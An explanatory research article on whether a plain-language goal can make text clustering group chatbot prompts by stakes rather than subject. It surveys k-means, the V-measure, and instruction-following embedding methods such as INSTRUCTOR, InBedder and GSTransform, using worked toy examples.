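# Clustering user prompts by the decision at hand: can a goal written in plain language steer the grouping?

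## Why the same prompts can be grouped by subject or by decision

Text clustering automatically sorts a collection of texts into groups of similar items, without a predefined list of categories. Researchers who study AI chatbots apply it to prompts, the messages that users type, because a large service receives far more of them than anyone could read. This definition leaves open what counts as similar. Two prompts can be similar in subject, such as medicine or travel, or in situation, meaning the decision the user faces. The situation includes the options, the people affected and the stakes, which are how much harm or loss could follow if the user or the AI gets it wrong.

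Eight invented prompts show the difference. They cover four subjects, with one low-stakes and one high-stakes prompt on each.

| Subject | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | What is the usual paracetamol dose for a toddler? It's for a school report. | What paracetamol dose can I give my feverish toddler tonight? |
| Cooking | Which wild mushrooms can people eat? I'm writing a pub quiz. | The wild mushrooms I picked have white gills. Can I fry them for dinner? |
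| Tax | How does capital gains tax on a house work? We cover it in class tomorrow. | I sold my house and my return is due tomorrow. Do I owe capital gains tax? |
| Travel | How long must a passport be valid for Thailand? My novel has a border scene. | My passport runs out in two months. Will Thailand let me in tomorrow? |

The table's rows divide the eight prompts into four pairs by subject, and its columns divide them into two groups of four by level of stakes. The two groupings are independent, so knowing a prompt's subject doesn't tell you its stakes. An editor planning a set of help pages would want the prompts grouped by subject, while a safety team deciding which answers deserve a second check would want them grouped by stakes. The safety team would also need someone to judge what counts as high stakes, since the prompts don't come with that label.

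### From text to clusters

The standard procedure has three steps: turn each text into numbers, group the numbers, and name the groups.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how a model computes one. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then produces a list of numbers for each token that reflects both the token and those around it. Pooling merges these lists into one list of fixed length, most simply by averaging them. Analysts usually compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

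The kind of similarity these distances express depends on the model's training, as Baidya stresses, and not on this computation. A model that has learned to place paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, because the two share few words. By the same reasoning, there is no particular reason to expect a model with no training signal about consequences to place the prompt about the feverish toddler near the one about the expiring passport.

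The grouping step most often uses k-means, an algorithm that divides embeddings into k groups around k centres. The analyst chooses k. As scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the user guide of a widely used programming library, sets it out, the algorithm begins with k starting centres, for example k texts picked at random. It assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the centres hardly move. The quantity it tries to make small is the inertia, the sum of squared distances from each embedding x to its nearest centre μ:

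$$\text{inertia} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

The procedure always converges, but sometimes to a mediocre solution that depends on where the centres started. Analysts therefore run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which presents a collection of a million conversations with language models, clustered user prompts from 100,000 of the English conversations. The researchers dropped prompts shorter than 32 or longer than 1,536 characters, embedded the rest with a model named all-mpnet-base-v2, and used k-means to form 20 clusters. They then gave GPT-4 the 100 prompts nearest each centre and asked for a summary of their central topic. Five clusters concerned coding and software, and three held unsafe topics. *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of human-like language in chatbots, used the same embedding model and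 k-means to sort prompts from this collection into 10 clusters. The researchers read examples from each cluster and chose names such as coding, politics and global issues, pop culture, and math questions. A couple of the names, such as life advice and creative writing, describe a type of request more than a field, and none describes a level of risk.

Some of that may come from the last step, naming the clusters. If GPT-4 is told to find the central topic, it will return a topic even when the prompts in a cluster share some other property. The naming step can use a different instruction, as it does in *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models. Clio embeds short summaries of conversations as lists of 768 numbers, runs k-means, and has Claude name each cluster. For clusters of user requests, the name must be an imperative sentence that captures what the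 user asked for. But a better name cannot move a prompt to another cluster, because the distances between embeddings have already determined which prompts are grouped together.

As a toy example, suppose the embedding of each of the eight prompts had just three numbers. The first two put the four subjects at the corners of a square, with medicine at (a, a), cooking at (a, −a), tax at (−a, a) and travel at (−a, −a). The third is b for a high-stakes prompt and −b for a low-stakes one. With k at 2, grouping by the table's columns, high stakes and low stakes, puts every prompt at a squared distance of 2a² from its group's centre, so the inertia is 16a². Grouping medicine with cooking and tax with travel makes the squared distance a² + b² and the inertia 8a² + 8b². The columns therefore have the lower inertia only if b is greater than a. With k at 4, grouping by the rows, one per subject, gives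 an inertia of 8b², while splitting each column into the same two pairs of subjects gives 8a². Splitting the columns again has the lower inertia only if b is greater than a.

Real embeddings have no axis marked "stakes", and the differences between subjects spread over many dimensions. But k-means works as it does in the toy case, grouping prompts by whichever differences account for the most distance. *Controllable Clustering with LLM-driven Embeddings* (Pang-Naylor, Manivasagan et al., 2025) found that in embeddings without steering, those tend to be differences of subject. An analyst who wants the columns has to stretch b, shrink a, or stop relying on these distances.

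### A grouping needs a purpose

Caruana, Elhawary and colleagues (2006) argued in *Meta Clustering* that how good a clustering is depends on what someone will do with it. When a program learns from labelled examples, an analyst can count its errors. Clustering has no such labels, so they called the task ill-defined. On this view, the data alone can't settle the choice between rows and columns. An analyst can use a criterion such as inertia to choose among the 4,140 ways to divide eight items into groups, most of which are plainly useless, but the grouping that scores best may not be the one the user needs.

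Their remedy was to generate many reasonable clusterings of the same data, group those clusterings by similarity, and let the user look through a few very different ones. Some years later, *Machine Learning Day 2013* (Caruana and Meila, 2013) announced a talk by Caruana titled "Clustering: Probably Approximately Useless?" He argued that a data set allows so many good clusterings that the one an algorithm returns is unlikely to be the one a given person needs.

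Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, asked whether any general procedure could rank clustering algorithms and concluded that one has to study clustering in the context of its end use. They proposed sorting clustering problems by application and developing separate tests for separate uses, which they thought more promising than searching for an algorithm that is best everywhere. *Single Data, Multiple Clusterings* (2009) gives the example of film reviews, which one reader may want to sort by genre and another by whether the reviewer liked the film. Pang-Naylor and colleagues give an example from IT support, where the same tickets need to be grouped differently to find out what users complain about most, what causes the problems, and why staff keep passing tickets on to someone else.

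A clustering can be called good or bad only once its purpose is known. If the purpose is to find the prompts that need a careful reply, for example, grouping them by the rows of the table works badly. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *CLUSTERFUSION* that a method must take the user's goal as an input, because the task is underspecified without it.

The goal is a sentence in which the analyst names the property to group texts by, such as "Group these prompts by how much harm a wrong answer could do." It leaves the groups to be discovered. That matters for an older concern, which Caruana also raised in the 2013 abstract, about how to make clustering do what people want while still letting it find groups they didn't expect. An analyst who already had a full list of groups would have a classification problem instead.

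### Scoring a grouping against labels

To test whether a goal changed the clusters, researchers compare them with labels that people assigned beforehand. The usual score is the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 1. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, built it from two requirements. A clustering is homogeneous if each cluster contains only texts with the same label, and complete if all texts with the same label are in the same cluster. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because putting every text in its own cluster is perfectly homogeneous and putting all of them in one cluster is perfectly complete.

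Both requirements become numbers through entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let C stand for the class of a randomly drawn prompt and K for its cluster. H(C) is the uncertainty about the class before anything is known: 1 bit for two equally common classes, 2 bits for four. H(C|K) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has learned which cluster the prompt is in. With n prompts in total, n_c of them in class c, n_k in cluster k and n_ck in both,

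$$H(C) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{n} \log_2 \frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad H(C|K) = -\sum_{k}\sum_{c} \frac{n_{ck}}{n} \log_2 \frac{n_{ck}}{n_k}$$

H(K) and H(K|C) follow by exchanging the roles of class and cluster. Homogeneity h, completeness c and the V-measure are then

$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C|K)}{H(C)}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(K|C)}{H(K)}, \qquad V = \frac{2hc}{h + c}$$

with h set to 1 if there is only one class, and c set to 1 if there is only one cluster. V is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are. Rosenberg and Hirschberg also allow a weight that favours one over the other, but the equal weighting is the common default.

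If each row of the table is a cluster, there are four clusters of two prompts each. We first score this clustering against the subject labels. Each cluster contains all the prompts on one subject and no others, so H(C|K) and H(K|C) are both 0. Homogeneity, completeness and V are therefore all 1.

The same four clusters that scored perfectly against the previous labels get the lowest possible score against the stakes labels. There are two classes of four prompts, so H(C) is 1 bit. Every cluster holds one low-stakes and one high-stakes prompt, so the sum for H(C|K) has eight terms, each equal to 1/8 × log₂(1/2), or −1/8. Negating the sum gives 1 bit. Knowing a prompt's cluster therefore removes no uncertainty about its class, and h is 1 − 1/1 = 0. The four prompts of each class lie in four different clusters, so H(K|C) and H(K) are both 2 bits, and completeness, c, is also 0. The harmonic mean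 of two zeros is 0 by convention.

Other ways to divide the eight prompts fall in between:

| Clustering | V against subject | V against stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairs, one per subject | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two groups of four, one per level of stakes | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Medicine with cooking, tax with travel | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Eight clusters of one prompt each | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One cluster of all eight | 0.00 | 0.00 |

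The fourth line puts each of the eight prompts in its own cluster. This groups nothing, yet it scores 0.50 against stakes because homogeneity is perfect, even though completeness is only one third. Chance also raises the score. V against the stakes labels averages 0.11 over every possible way to split the eight prompts into two groups of four, and 0.29 over every way to split them into four pairs. The scikit-learn guide warns that random clusters do not score zero and that the inflation grows with the number of clusters. It describes the problem as negligible with more than a thousand texts and fewer than ten clusters, and recommends a chance-corrected measure such as the adjusted Rand index for smaller samples. The V-measure is also stricter than a count of correct placements. Swapping one prompt from each column of the table leaves six of the eight in the right group but lowers V from 1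 to 0.19.

A high score therefore shows only that a grouping matches the particular labels it was scored against. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten large language models on 37 tasks, nine of them clustering tasks. The embeddings were grouped with k-means. The language models received all the documents in one prompt, together with the correct number of clusters, and returned the assignments. The best embedding model reached a V-measure (multiplied by 100) of 66.7, and the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 66.6. One pass through all 37 tasks cost about 154 US dollars with Gemini and about 11 cents with an embedding model of comparable overall quality. That is a strong case for embeddings and k-means as the default. But the texts were scientific papers and posts from sites such as Reddit and StackExchange, where the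 natural labels are fields and forums. A model can do very well on such material and still be unable to tell a prompt for a school report from one about a sick child. Testing for that requires a doubly labelled collection, in which the texts carry two independent sets of labels, as the eight prompts do on a very small scale.

### Why anyone would want groups by decision

One reason comes from attempts to record which values an AI system should follow in which contexts. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a study in which a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer one of three difficult questions: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do homework, and a request to describe the weapons used by the January 6th rioters. From each interview, a language model wrote a values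 card, a short list of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. Participants then judged whether moving from one card to another made a person wiser in a particular context. The resulting "moral graph" has 85 values connected by 100 of these judgements. Each judgement applies only to its own context, so a system must work out which context a new prompt belongs to before it can use the graph. One context in the paper is "When advising someone in distress". That could fit the parent of the feverish toddler and perhaps the traveller with the expiring passport, but not the pupil with the school report, although the pupil and the parent ask about the same drug.

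Whether contexts can serve this purpose depends on how they are produced. Formally, a context is a short string, written by a language model, that picks out a morally relevant aspect of a scenario. For a new conversation, the model writes new contexts and looks for matching ones in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues merge values cards that have the same meaning by using embeddings to find nearby cards, then having a language model check them against written criteria. They describe no such procedure for contexts, and they remark elsewhere that their experiments simply used the prompt as the context. This hardly matters with three prompts. With a hundred thousand, the same kind of situation would appear under many different wordings, the judgements about it would be split among them, and somebody would have to decide which contexts are the same. If an embedding made that decision by subject,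 the values meant for the parent would be applied to the pupil.

Participants in the study also saw values from their own scenario mixed with values from the other two, and picked the ones they thought wise to apply. They chose values from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and values from the others 38.3% of the time. So the same values can apply across subjects, which counts against subject matter as the boundary. The result is weaker evidence of what the right boundary would be, because the values shown had already been filtered for similarity to the participant's own value, and three scenarios give few chances to find where a value doesn't apply.

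### Three ways to bring in a goal

Researchers have tried to make clusters follow a stated goal in three main ways. Some embedding models accept an instruction prefix, which states the goal before the text and is meant to change the distances between embeddings. Other methods have a language model read a sample of the texts and describe groups that suit the goal, then assign each text to the description it fits. A third approach clusters the texts with ordinary embeddings and has a language model correct the result, for instance by judging whether two texts near a border belong together. Xu and colleagues observe that in most work with language models, the clusters still depend mainly on the embedding, with the language model in a supporting role. In those cases, the goal must have enough influence to outweigh the embedding's original distances.

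## INSTRUCTOR and InBedder: embeddings that take an instruction

Writing the goal in front of each text achieves little with an ordinary embedding model, which processes the goal as more text, identical for every prompt. If this prefix only moved all the embeddings by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them would not change and k-means would return the same clusters. An instruction prefix can regroup prompts only if it changes some distances more than others, and a model has to learn to do that.

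### INSTRUCTOR: one model for many tasks

Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) presented INSTRUCTOR, an early embedding model trained to take instructions, in *One Embedder, Any Task*. Embedding models at the time did well on one kind of task and poorly on others, and the researchers wanted a single model that a user could adapt by describing the task. INSTRUCTOR reads the instruction I and the text x as one sequence, written I ⊕ x. It then averages its representations of only the tokens in x to produce the embedding E(I ⊕ x), so the instruction can affect the embedding only by changing how the transformer represents the words of the text.

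The training is contrastive, which means that the model learns from pairs of texts that belong together and pairs that don't. Let y⁺ be a text that belongs with x, such as a document that answers the question x, and let B contain y⁺ and several texts that do not belong with x. The similarity of two texts and the quantity that training makes as large as possible are

$$s(x,y)=\cos\big(E(I_x\oplus x),\,E(I_y\oplus y)\big), \qquad \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\gamma}}{\sum_{y\in B}e^{s(x,y)/\gamma}}$$

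The constant γ was 0.01, so a text whose cosine similarity with x is 0.05 higher than another's counts about 148 times as much in the sum.

Su and colleagues assembled 330 datasets for this. Thirty were existing collections of matched texts, such as questions with their answers. The other 300 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written definitions. For the classification tasks among these, the researchers paired texts that an ordinary embedding placed close together. A pair was positive if the two texts had the same label and negative if their labels differed. The two prompts about a toddler's paracetamol dose would make an ideal negative pair if a dataset labelled them by stakes.

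For the 30 other datasets, the researchers wrote instructions using a template that names a domain, a type of text and a task, as in "Represent the Wikipedia question for retrieving supporting documents". These instructions describe where a text comes from and how it will be used, but rarely name a property by which to compare texts. To test the model on clustering medical papers, the researchers used the instruction "Represent the Medicine statement for retrieval", which gives a subject and a use but no property to group by.

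On 70 test tasks, 66 of them new to the model, INSTRUCTOR scored 3.4% higher on average than the best earlier model, which had more than ten times as many parameters. On the 11 clustering tasks, its average V-measure (multiplied by 100) was 45.3, compared with 41.6 for the model it was trained from.

These gains are real, but they could arise without the instruction steering anything. Su and colleagues found that replacing the instruction with just the dataset's name still improved on the starting model. They also found that training on a mixture of tasks hurt a model without instructions and helped one with them. Both results are consistent with the instruction mainly telling the model what kind of task it is working on. The training setup also fits this explanation. Each batch came from a single dataset, so that the model could not reject a wrong candidate merely because it came from another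 task. The model therefore compared texts only within one task at a time, and never had to match the same text to different neighbours under different instructions.

### InBedder: embedding the answer to a question

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Answer is All You Need*, set out to build a model that does make that choice. They began from the definition of a conditional similarity, the similarity of two texts X and X′ given an instruction I. With an instruction prefix it is

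$$\text{Sim}(X, X' \mid I) = \text{Sim}\big(\text{Emb}(I \oplus X),\ \text{Emb}(I \oplus X')\big)$$

InBedder treats the instruction as a question about the text and embeds the answer that a language model would give. For the sentences "I love cats" and "I love dogs", a model would answer yes to "Do they love animals?" both times, so the two embeddings should be close. If the question were "What animals do they love?", the answers would differ and the embeddings should be far apart.

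A language model doesn't have to write an answer out for an analyst to embed it. At every token, each layer of the transformer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers from which the last layer predicts the next token. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of turning these states into one embedding, and a sixth that discards them:

| Readout | What goes into the embedding |
|---|---|
| Prompt average | The mean of the hidden states for the instruction and text |
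| Answer average | The mean of the hidden states that produce the answer |
| First answer token | The one state from which the model predicts the answer's first token |
| Last answer token | The final state of the answer |
| Overall average | The mean of all states, prompt and answer together |
| Re-encoding | The written answer, passed to a separate embedding model |

They first tried these on Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model. The answer average beat the prompt average, and mixing the two did not help. Re-encoding did best, especially when they sampled several answers and averaged the embeddings.

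As *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) describes, a language model of this type reads from left to right, so no token can draw on what comes after it. If the text comes before the question, as it does in InBedder's input format, the hidden states of the text are the same whatever the question is. Including them in the average dilutes the few states that do respond to the question, which helps to explain why the prompt average is weak.

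The chat model's answers had another flaw. Many began with phrases such as "Based on the input provided", which are the same for every text and so don't help distinguish one text from another. Scores rose slightly when Peng and colleagues left out the hidden states behind these phrases. They then trained a model to answer without such openings, using 11 question-answering datasets with about 200,000 examples, each consisting of a passage, a question and an answer. They removed stopwords, common words such as "the" and "of", from the answers. The shortened answers, such as "use sea water", had an average length of 2.89. They chose datasets whose answers are generally not copied from the passage, so that the model would learn to express what a passage implies.

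InBedder is trained on these examples as an ordinary language model, without contrastive pairs, to predict the short answer from the passage and the question. After training, the hidden state that produces the first answer token gave the best embedding by a wide margin. Because the answers are short, that single state holds most of the answer. The method therefore takes little compute for a language model, since it needs only one pass over the text and doesn't have to generate an answer.

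*Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (Yamada and Zhang, 2025) presents PonTE, a method that gets brevity without training. PonTE asks an existing language model to express the text in one word "in terms of" a stated condition, and uses the hidden state of the request's last token as the embedding.

### A test in which the correct ranking reverses

Standard benchmarks can't show whether a model follows an instruction, because each text has only one correct set of neighbours. Peng and colleagues therefore built IntentEmotion, a triplet test on messages from bank customers. They had GPT-4 write an optimistic and a frustrated version of a message with the same intent, then change the intent of both versions while keeping the emotion. For example, the anchor might be a frustrated message about a card that hasn't arrived, and the two candidates an optimistic message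 about the same late card and a frustrated message about an exchange rate. The late-card message should be closer to the anchor if the instruction is about what the customer needs, and the exchange-rate message should be closer if it is about how the customer feels.

The test has 12,320 triplets, half for intent and half for emotion, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. The two halves contain the same triplets with the correct answer reversed. An embedding that doesn't respond to the instruction gives the same ranking both times, so if it is right on a share p of the intent triplets, it is right on 1 − p of the emotion triplets. Its score is then

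$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{p+(1-p)} = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

On a scale of 0 to 100, no such embedding can score above 50. Peng and colleagues reported the following results, together with two further tests:

| Model | IntentEmotion | News by topic and by place | Instructed sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, without an instruction | 30.24 | 50.07 | 0.00 |
| INSTRUCTOR | 47.96 | 49.96 | −15.02 |
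| Llama-2-7b-chat, answers re-encoded | 79.32 | 29.41 | 16.56 |
| InBedder, 7 billion parameters, stopwords kept in training | 83.64 | 52.72 | 21.10 |
| InBedder, 7 billion parameters | 89.68 | 64.65 | 22.07 |
| InBedder, 355 million parameters | 91.07 | 51.18 | 14.81 |

E5 is an ordinary embedding model. Its score of 30.24 means that it ranked about 81% of the triplets by the same property, regardless of which of the two the test asked for. INSTRUCTOR's 47.96 is higher but still below 50. A model that ignored the instruction would score the same if it ranked 60% of the triplets by one property and 40% by the other. Such a model could not reach InBedder's 89.68. Even if InBedder were right on every triplet for one property, it would need to be right on 81% of those for the other to get that score.

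The news column uses *New York Times* articles labelled by both topic and place. The researchers clustered the articles once under each instruction, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two V-measures. INSTRUCTOR did no better here than E5 did without any instruction. The small InBedder, the best model on the triplets, was barely ahead of them. Llama-2-7b-chat did much worse than E5, despite scoring 79.32 on the triplets. A triplet only requires an embedding to be slightly closer to the right one of two candidates. Good clusters are much harder to form, because the embeddings of hundreds of articles must all lie near others with the same label. A high triplet score is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model will group prompts well. The short answers also matter a lot, since training on the unprocessed ones lowered the large InBedder's score in this column by 12 points.

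The last column comes from InstructSTSB, a test that uses questions as instructions. GPT-4 wrote two questions for each pair of sentences, one whose answers tell the sentences apart and one whose answers do not. The score is the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the cosine of the two embeddings and the correct judgement of same or different. An embedding without instructions scores exactly 0. INSTRUCTOR's negative score means that it tended to place two sentences closer together under the question that should have separated them. InBedder's score of 22.07 is in the right direction but modest, since perfect separation would score about 87.

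Training with instructions has improved since INSTRUCTOR. Luo and Chatziafratis ran IntentEmotion on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a recent model that takes an instruction prefix. They add the two success rates instead of taking the harmonic mean, so a model that ignores the question scores 100 and one that always follows it scores 200. Qwen3-Embedding scored 190. This shows that contrastive training with a prefix can produce a model that follows a question about emotion or intent, which INSTRUCTOR's result had left in doubt. But the same model scored −1.7 on InstructSTSB. The researchers speculate that it has learned to adjust all the embeddings of a task together, which works when one instruction covers the whole collection but fails when each pair of sentences has its own. A goal such as stakes would apply to the whole collection, so this weakness matters less for clustering prompts than for a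 search engine.

In *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), InBedder ranked first among the models compared on IntentEmotion and the news articles, but 20th on a broad benchmark of general embedding tasks. gte-Qwen2 ranked first on the general tasks and 18th on the two instruction tests, so an analyst who picks a model from a general leaderboard may get one that hardly responds to a goal. The paper's own model, GIRCSE, generates a few extra tokens before it forms the embedding, and contrastive training shapes these tokens for similarity instead of readability. It ranked second or third on the instruction tests and fifth or sixth on the general tasks.

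### Correct, implicit and incorrect instructions

An instruction might raise a score simply by adding text. To check this, Peng and colleagues clustered five datasets under correct, implicit and incorrect instructions, with ten of each kind generated by GPT-4. For a collection of news, a correct instruction was "Could you summarize the key topic of the article?" An implicit one, "What's making the headlines in today's paper?", hints at the same property. An incorrect one was about whether the article mentions significant data or statistics. If a model follows instructions, the correct and implicit ones should give better clusters than the incorrect ones.

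InBedder showed larger gaps than INSTRUCTOR and Llama-2-7b-chat between correct and incorrect instructions, and between implicit and incorrect ones. Its average score under correct instructions was also higher. Anyone who tries a goal about stakes could use the same control. If "What would a mistake cost?" and "Does the prompt contain a number?" produce clusters that agree equally well with stakes labels, the wording of the goal made no difference. Two studies from 2026 examine how much the scores vary among correct wordings.

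One of the five datasets comes fairly close to the problem of situation and stakes, because its texts all concern the same subject. It contains 2,296 student reviews of professors, and GPT-4 labeled each one by the aspect under review: personal qualities, workload, assessment or difficulty. InBedder's best cluster had 383 reviews, of which 327 were about personal qualities. Its worst had 816, of which only 338 shared the most common label, difficulty. Across all four clusters, only 51% of the reviews had their cluster's most common label, though that is well above the 25% that any single label covers in the dataset.

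### GSTransform: changing embeddings that already exist

With an instruction prefix, the analyst must embed the whole collection again for every new goal. In *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid this with GSTransform, which adjusts existing embeddings without changing the model that produced them. They assume that ordinary embeddings already contain the information relevant to an instruction, but with too little weight.

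The procedure starts from a random sample of 3,000 texts:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, summarises each text in at most ten words, following the instruction.
2. An ordinary embedding model embeds the summaries, and k-means sorts them into 50 clusters.
3. The language model names each cluster after seeing texts from inside and outside it, so that the name captures what sets the cluster apart.
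4. The language model reads the 3,000 original texts and assigns each to one of the named categories.
5. A small model learns to transform the ordinary embeddings so that texts in the same category move together and the others move apart.

The small model has two parts, both linear. An encoder turns an ordinary embedding x into a new one, e, and a decoder tries to recover x from e. Training minimises the error of that recovery, so that general meaning survives, plus a contrastive loss. With D for the distance between two new embeddings, y for a text's category, N for the set of texts and m for a minimum distance between categories, the contrastive loss is

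$$\mathcal{L}_{contr} = \frac{1}{|N|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\mathbf{1}_{y_i=y_j}\,D(e_i,e_j)^2+\mathbf{1}_{y_i\neq y_j}\,\max\big(0,\,m-D(e_i,e_j)\big)^2\Big)$$

The first term penalises distance between texts in the same category, and the second penalises texts from different categories that lie closer than m. The trained encoder then transforms the embeddings of the entire collection without processing the texts again. On 67,100 patents, GSTransform took 87 seconds for each new instruction, compared with more than eight hours for the large InBedder. It also needs the ordinary embeddings in advance, which took 28 minutes to compute but can be reused for every instruction.

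Feng and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets. They wrote their own instructions and drew new triplets, so their figures for the older models differ somewhat from those of Peng and colleagues. The ordinary model in this table is Mxbai, and GSTransform works on its embeddings:

| Test | Mxbai | INSTRUCTOR | InBedder, 7 billion | GSTransform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News by topic and by place | 54.95 | 53.88 | 72.70 | 73.92 |
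| Intent and emotion triplets | 35.37 | 51.96 | 90.18 | 96.30 |
| Counterfactual sentences in product reviews | 0.13 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 34.14 |
| Triplets of toxic and non-toxic comments | 55.67 | 53.75 | 55.41 | 63.53 |
| Mean of all nine datasets | 45.60 | 45.42 | 55.31 | 66.01 |

INSTRUCTOR's mean score is no higher than the ordinary model's. InBedder's mean is higher, but its advantage disappears on the counterfactual and toxic texts. A counterfactual sentence describes something that didn't happen, as in "I wish I would have loved this one". Counterfactual and toxic texts, like high-stakes ones, can be about any subject. Random guessing would score 50 on the toxic comments, so InBedder's 55.41 means it hardly responded to a question about toxicity, although it follows questions about emotion very well.

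GSTransform stretches the differences between real embeddings that matter for the goal and shrinks the rest, which is what the toy example with three numbers needed. But a linear transformation can only stretch differences that the embeddings contain, which may be why toxicity remained hard. Raising the sample from 1,000 texts to 5,000 increased the score only from 61.80 to 64.20. Mistakes in the language model's labels could also have limited the score.

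The summaries matter most for properties that call for judgement. When Feng and colleagues left them out, the score on a collection labelled by hatefulness and by language fell from 52.45 to 16.21, and the score for toxicity fell from 63.53 to 57.55. The score for counterfactual sentences rose slightly, perhaps because their grammar already marks them as counterfactual. A goal about stakes would probably resemble hatefulness, in that a person or a model has to read the text and state the property before an embedding can capture it.

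A related method selects parts of an embedding instead of transforming it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's hidden states down into many separate features, most of them inactive on any given text. Theirs has 65,536 features, and a language model has labelled most of them with a short description. To cluster by a stated property, the researchers keep only the features whose descriptions resemble a key phrase, and group texts by which of these features are active. They tested this on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, using the 500 features closest to "step by step reasoning". The clusters followed the style of the solution. One used words like "First" and "Then", another gave reasons with "so" and "since", and a third went straight to the calculation.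 INSTRUCTOR, when instructed to cluster by reasoning style, instead grouped the solutions by the subject matter of the problems, such as time, money and physical objects. However, the style clusters were harder to tell apart by their descriptions. Given only the cluster descriptions, a language model assigned between 55% and 75% of the texts in each style cluster correctly, compared with 88% and 98% for two of INSTRUCTOR's three clusters. Clustering by stakes would also be harder with this autoencoder, because its supplier had removed many of the features related to harm.

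### A question about stakes, put to two prompts

Two medical prompts from the table of eight illustrate what these methods would need to group prompts by stakes. A pupil wants the usual paracetamol dose for a school report, and a parent wants to treat a feverish toddler tonight. The analyst turns the goal into a question, "What could go wrong if the answer is mistaken?" InBedder processes the prompt followed by the question, and the analyst keeps the hidden state from which the model would predict the first token of its answer. If the answer were "wrong fact" for the pupil and "overdose" for the parent (both answers are invented), the embeddings would lie apart, as the goal requires, even though the prompts share a subject and a drug.

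The model might also answer "overdose" both times, since both prompts ask how much paracetamol a toddler can have. Only the remark about the school report distinguishes them, and the model must infer from it that no child is about to take the drug. Even correct answers could divide the high-stakes prompts almost by subject. For the traveller whose passport is about to expire, the answer would be something like "refused entry", which an embedding may well place far from "overdose". The high-stakes prompts would then separate into medical, financial and legal harms. The analyst could instead ask "How serious would a mistake be?" Answers such as "severe" and "minor" mean much the same on every subject, but the model would have to make the whole judgement of severity.

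None of the tests above requires an inference of this kind. In IntentEmotion, GPT-4 was told to make the messages optimistic or frustrated, so the emotion shows in the wording. It changed the intent mostly by changing objects or actions, such as a card or a payment, so "intent" in this test is closer to subject matter than to the decision a customer faces. Most of the news articles name the country or its people.

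We can estimate how much this helps because Luo and Chatziafratis separated the articles that name the country from those that only imply it. Their method, Attention Relay, records how much attention a language model gives each word of a text when it is about to answer a question, then uses these weights inside an ordinary embedding model. With it, five models that take no instruction rose from 100 to between 125 and 158 on IntentEmotion. When grouping the news articles by place, four of the five gained two to six times as much on articles that named the country as on those that only implied it. The researchers explain that the weights can select among things the embedding model has computed but can't add knowledge, such as which country a city is in. Likewise, in the parent's prompt, the weights could emphasise "feverish" and "tonight" but couldn't add the fact that too much paracetamol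 damages the liver.

The fifth model, Qwen3-Embedding, gained about as much when the country was only implied. It is the only one of the five built on a language model, which suggests that such models retain more of what a text leaves unsaid. In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to expect too much of this. They tested leading embedding models on seven datasets that require working out what a speaker implies, what attitude the speaker takes, or what a text conveys politically and socially. The models were only slightly better than a simple count of the words in each text, although they beat that baseline by a wide margin on ordinary classification. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which favor shared words and paraphrase. The seven datasets don't cover stakes either, so a direct test would need triplets in which the two texts that should be closest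 share only their level of stakes.

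## Three text collections labelled two ways: can an instruction change the grouping?

When each text is labelled by both subject and a second property, an analyst can check whether an instruction makes the texts group by the second property and whether they still group by subject. Pang-Naylor and colleagues, from Harvey Mudd College, the software company ServiceNow and the University of Trento, prepared three such collections for an experiment published in November 2025. They tried to cluster the texts by the second property instead of by subject, either by adding an instruction prefix or by having a language model rewrite each text before embedding it. They also asked whether the analyst has to name the groups in advance.

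### The collections and their labels

| Collection | Texts | Subject label | Second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 1,000 | Topic of the inquiry (4, such as account or financial) | Sentiment (positive or rude) |
| StackOverflow | 414 | Programming language (TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Bash/shell) | Question intent (debugging, implementation, conceptual) |
| Reddit | 10,318 | Subreddit, a forum on one subject (5, such as League of Legends) | Speech type (10, such as answer, humour or agreement) |

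The customer support messages come from the language technology company Bitext, which used a program to generate them from a smaller set of natural texts. Bitext tags each message for features of its language, including politeness and offensive words. It supplies no sentiment label, so the labels "positive" and "rude" presumably come from these tags. Its example of a polite message is "could you help me activate my SIM card, please?", and its example of an offensive one contains a swearword. A reader can therefore often tell the sentiment from a word or two.

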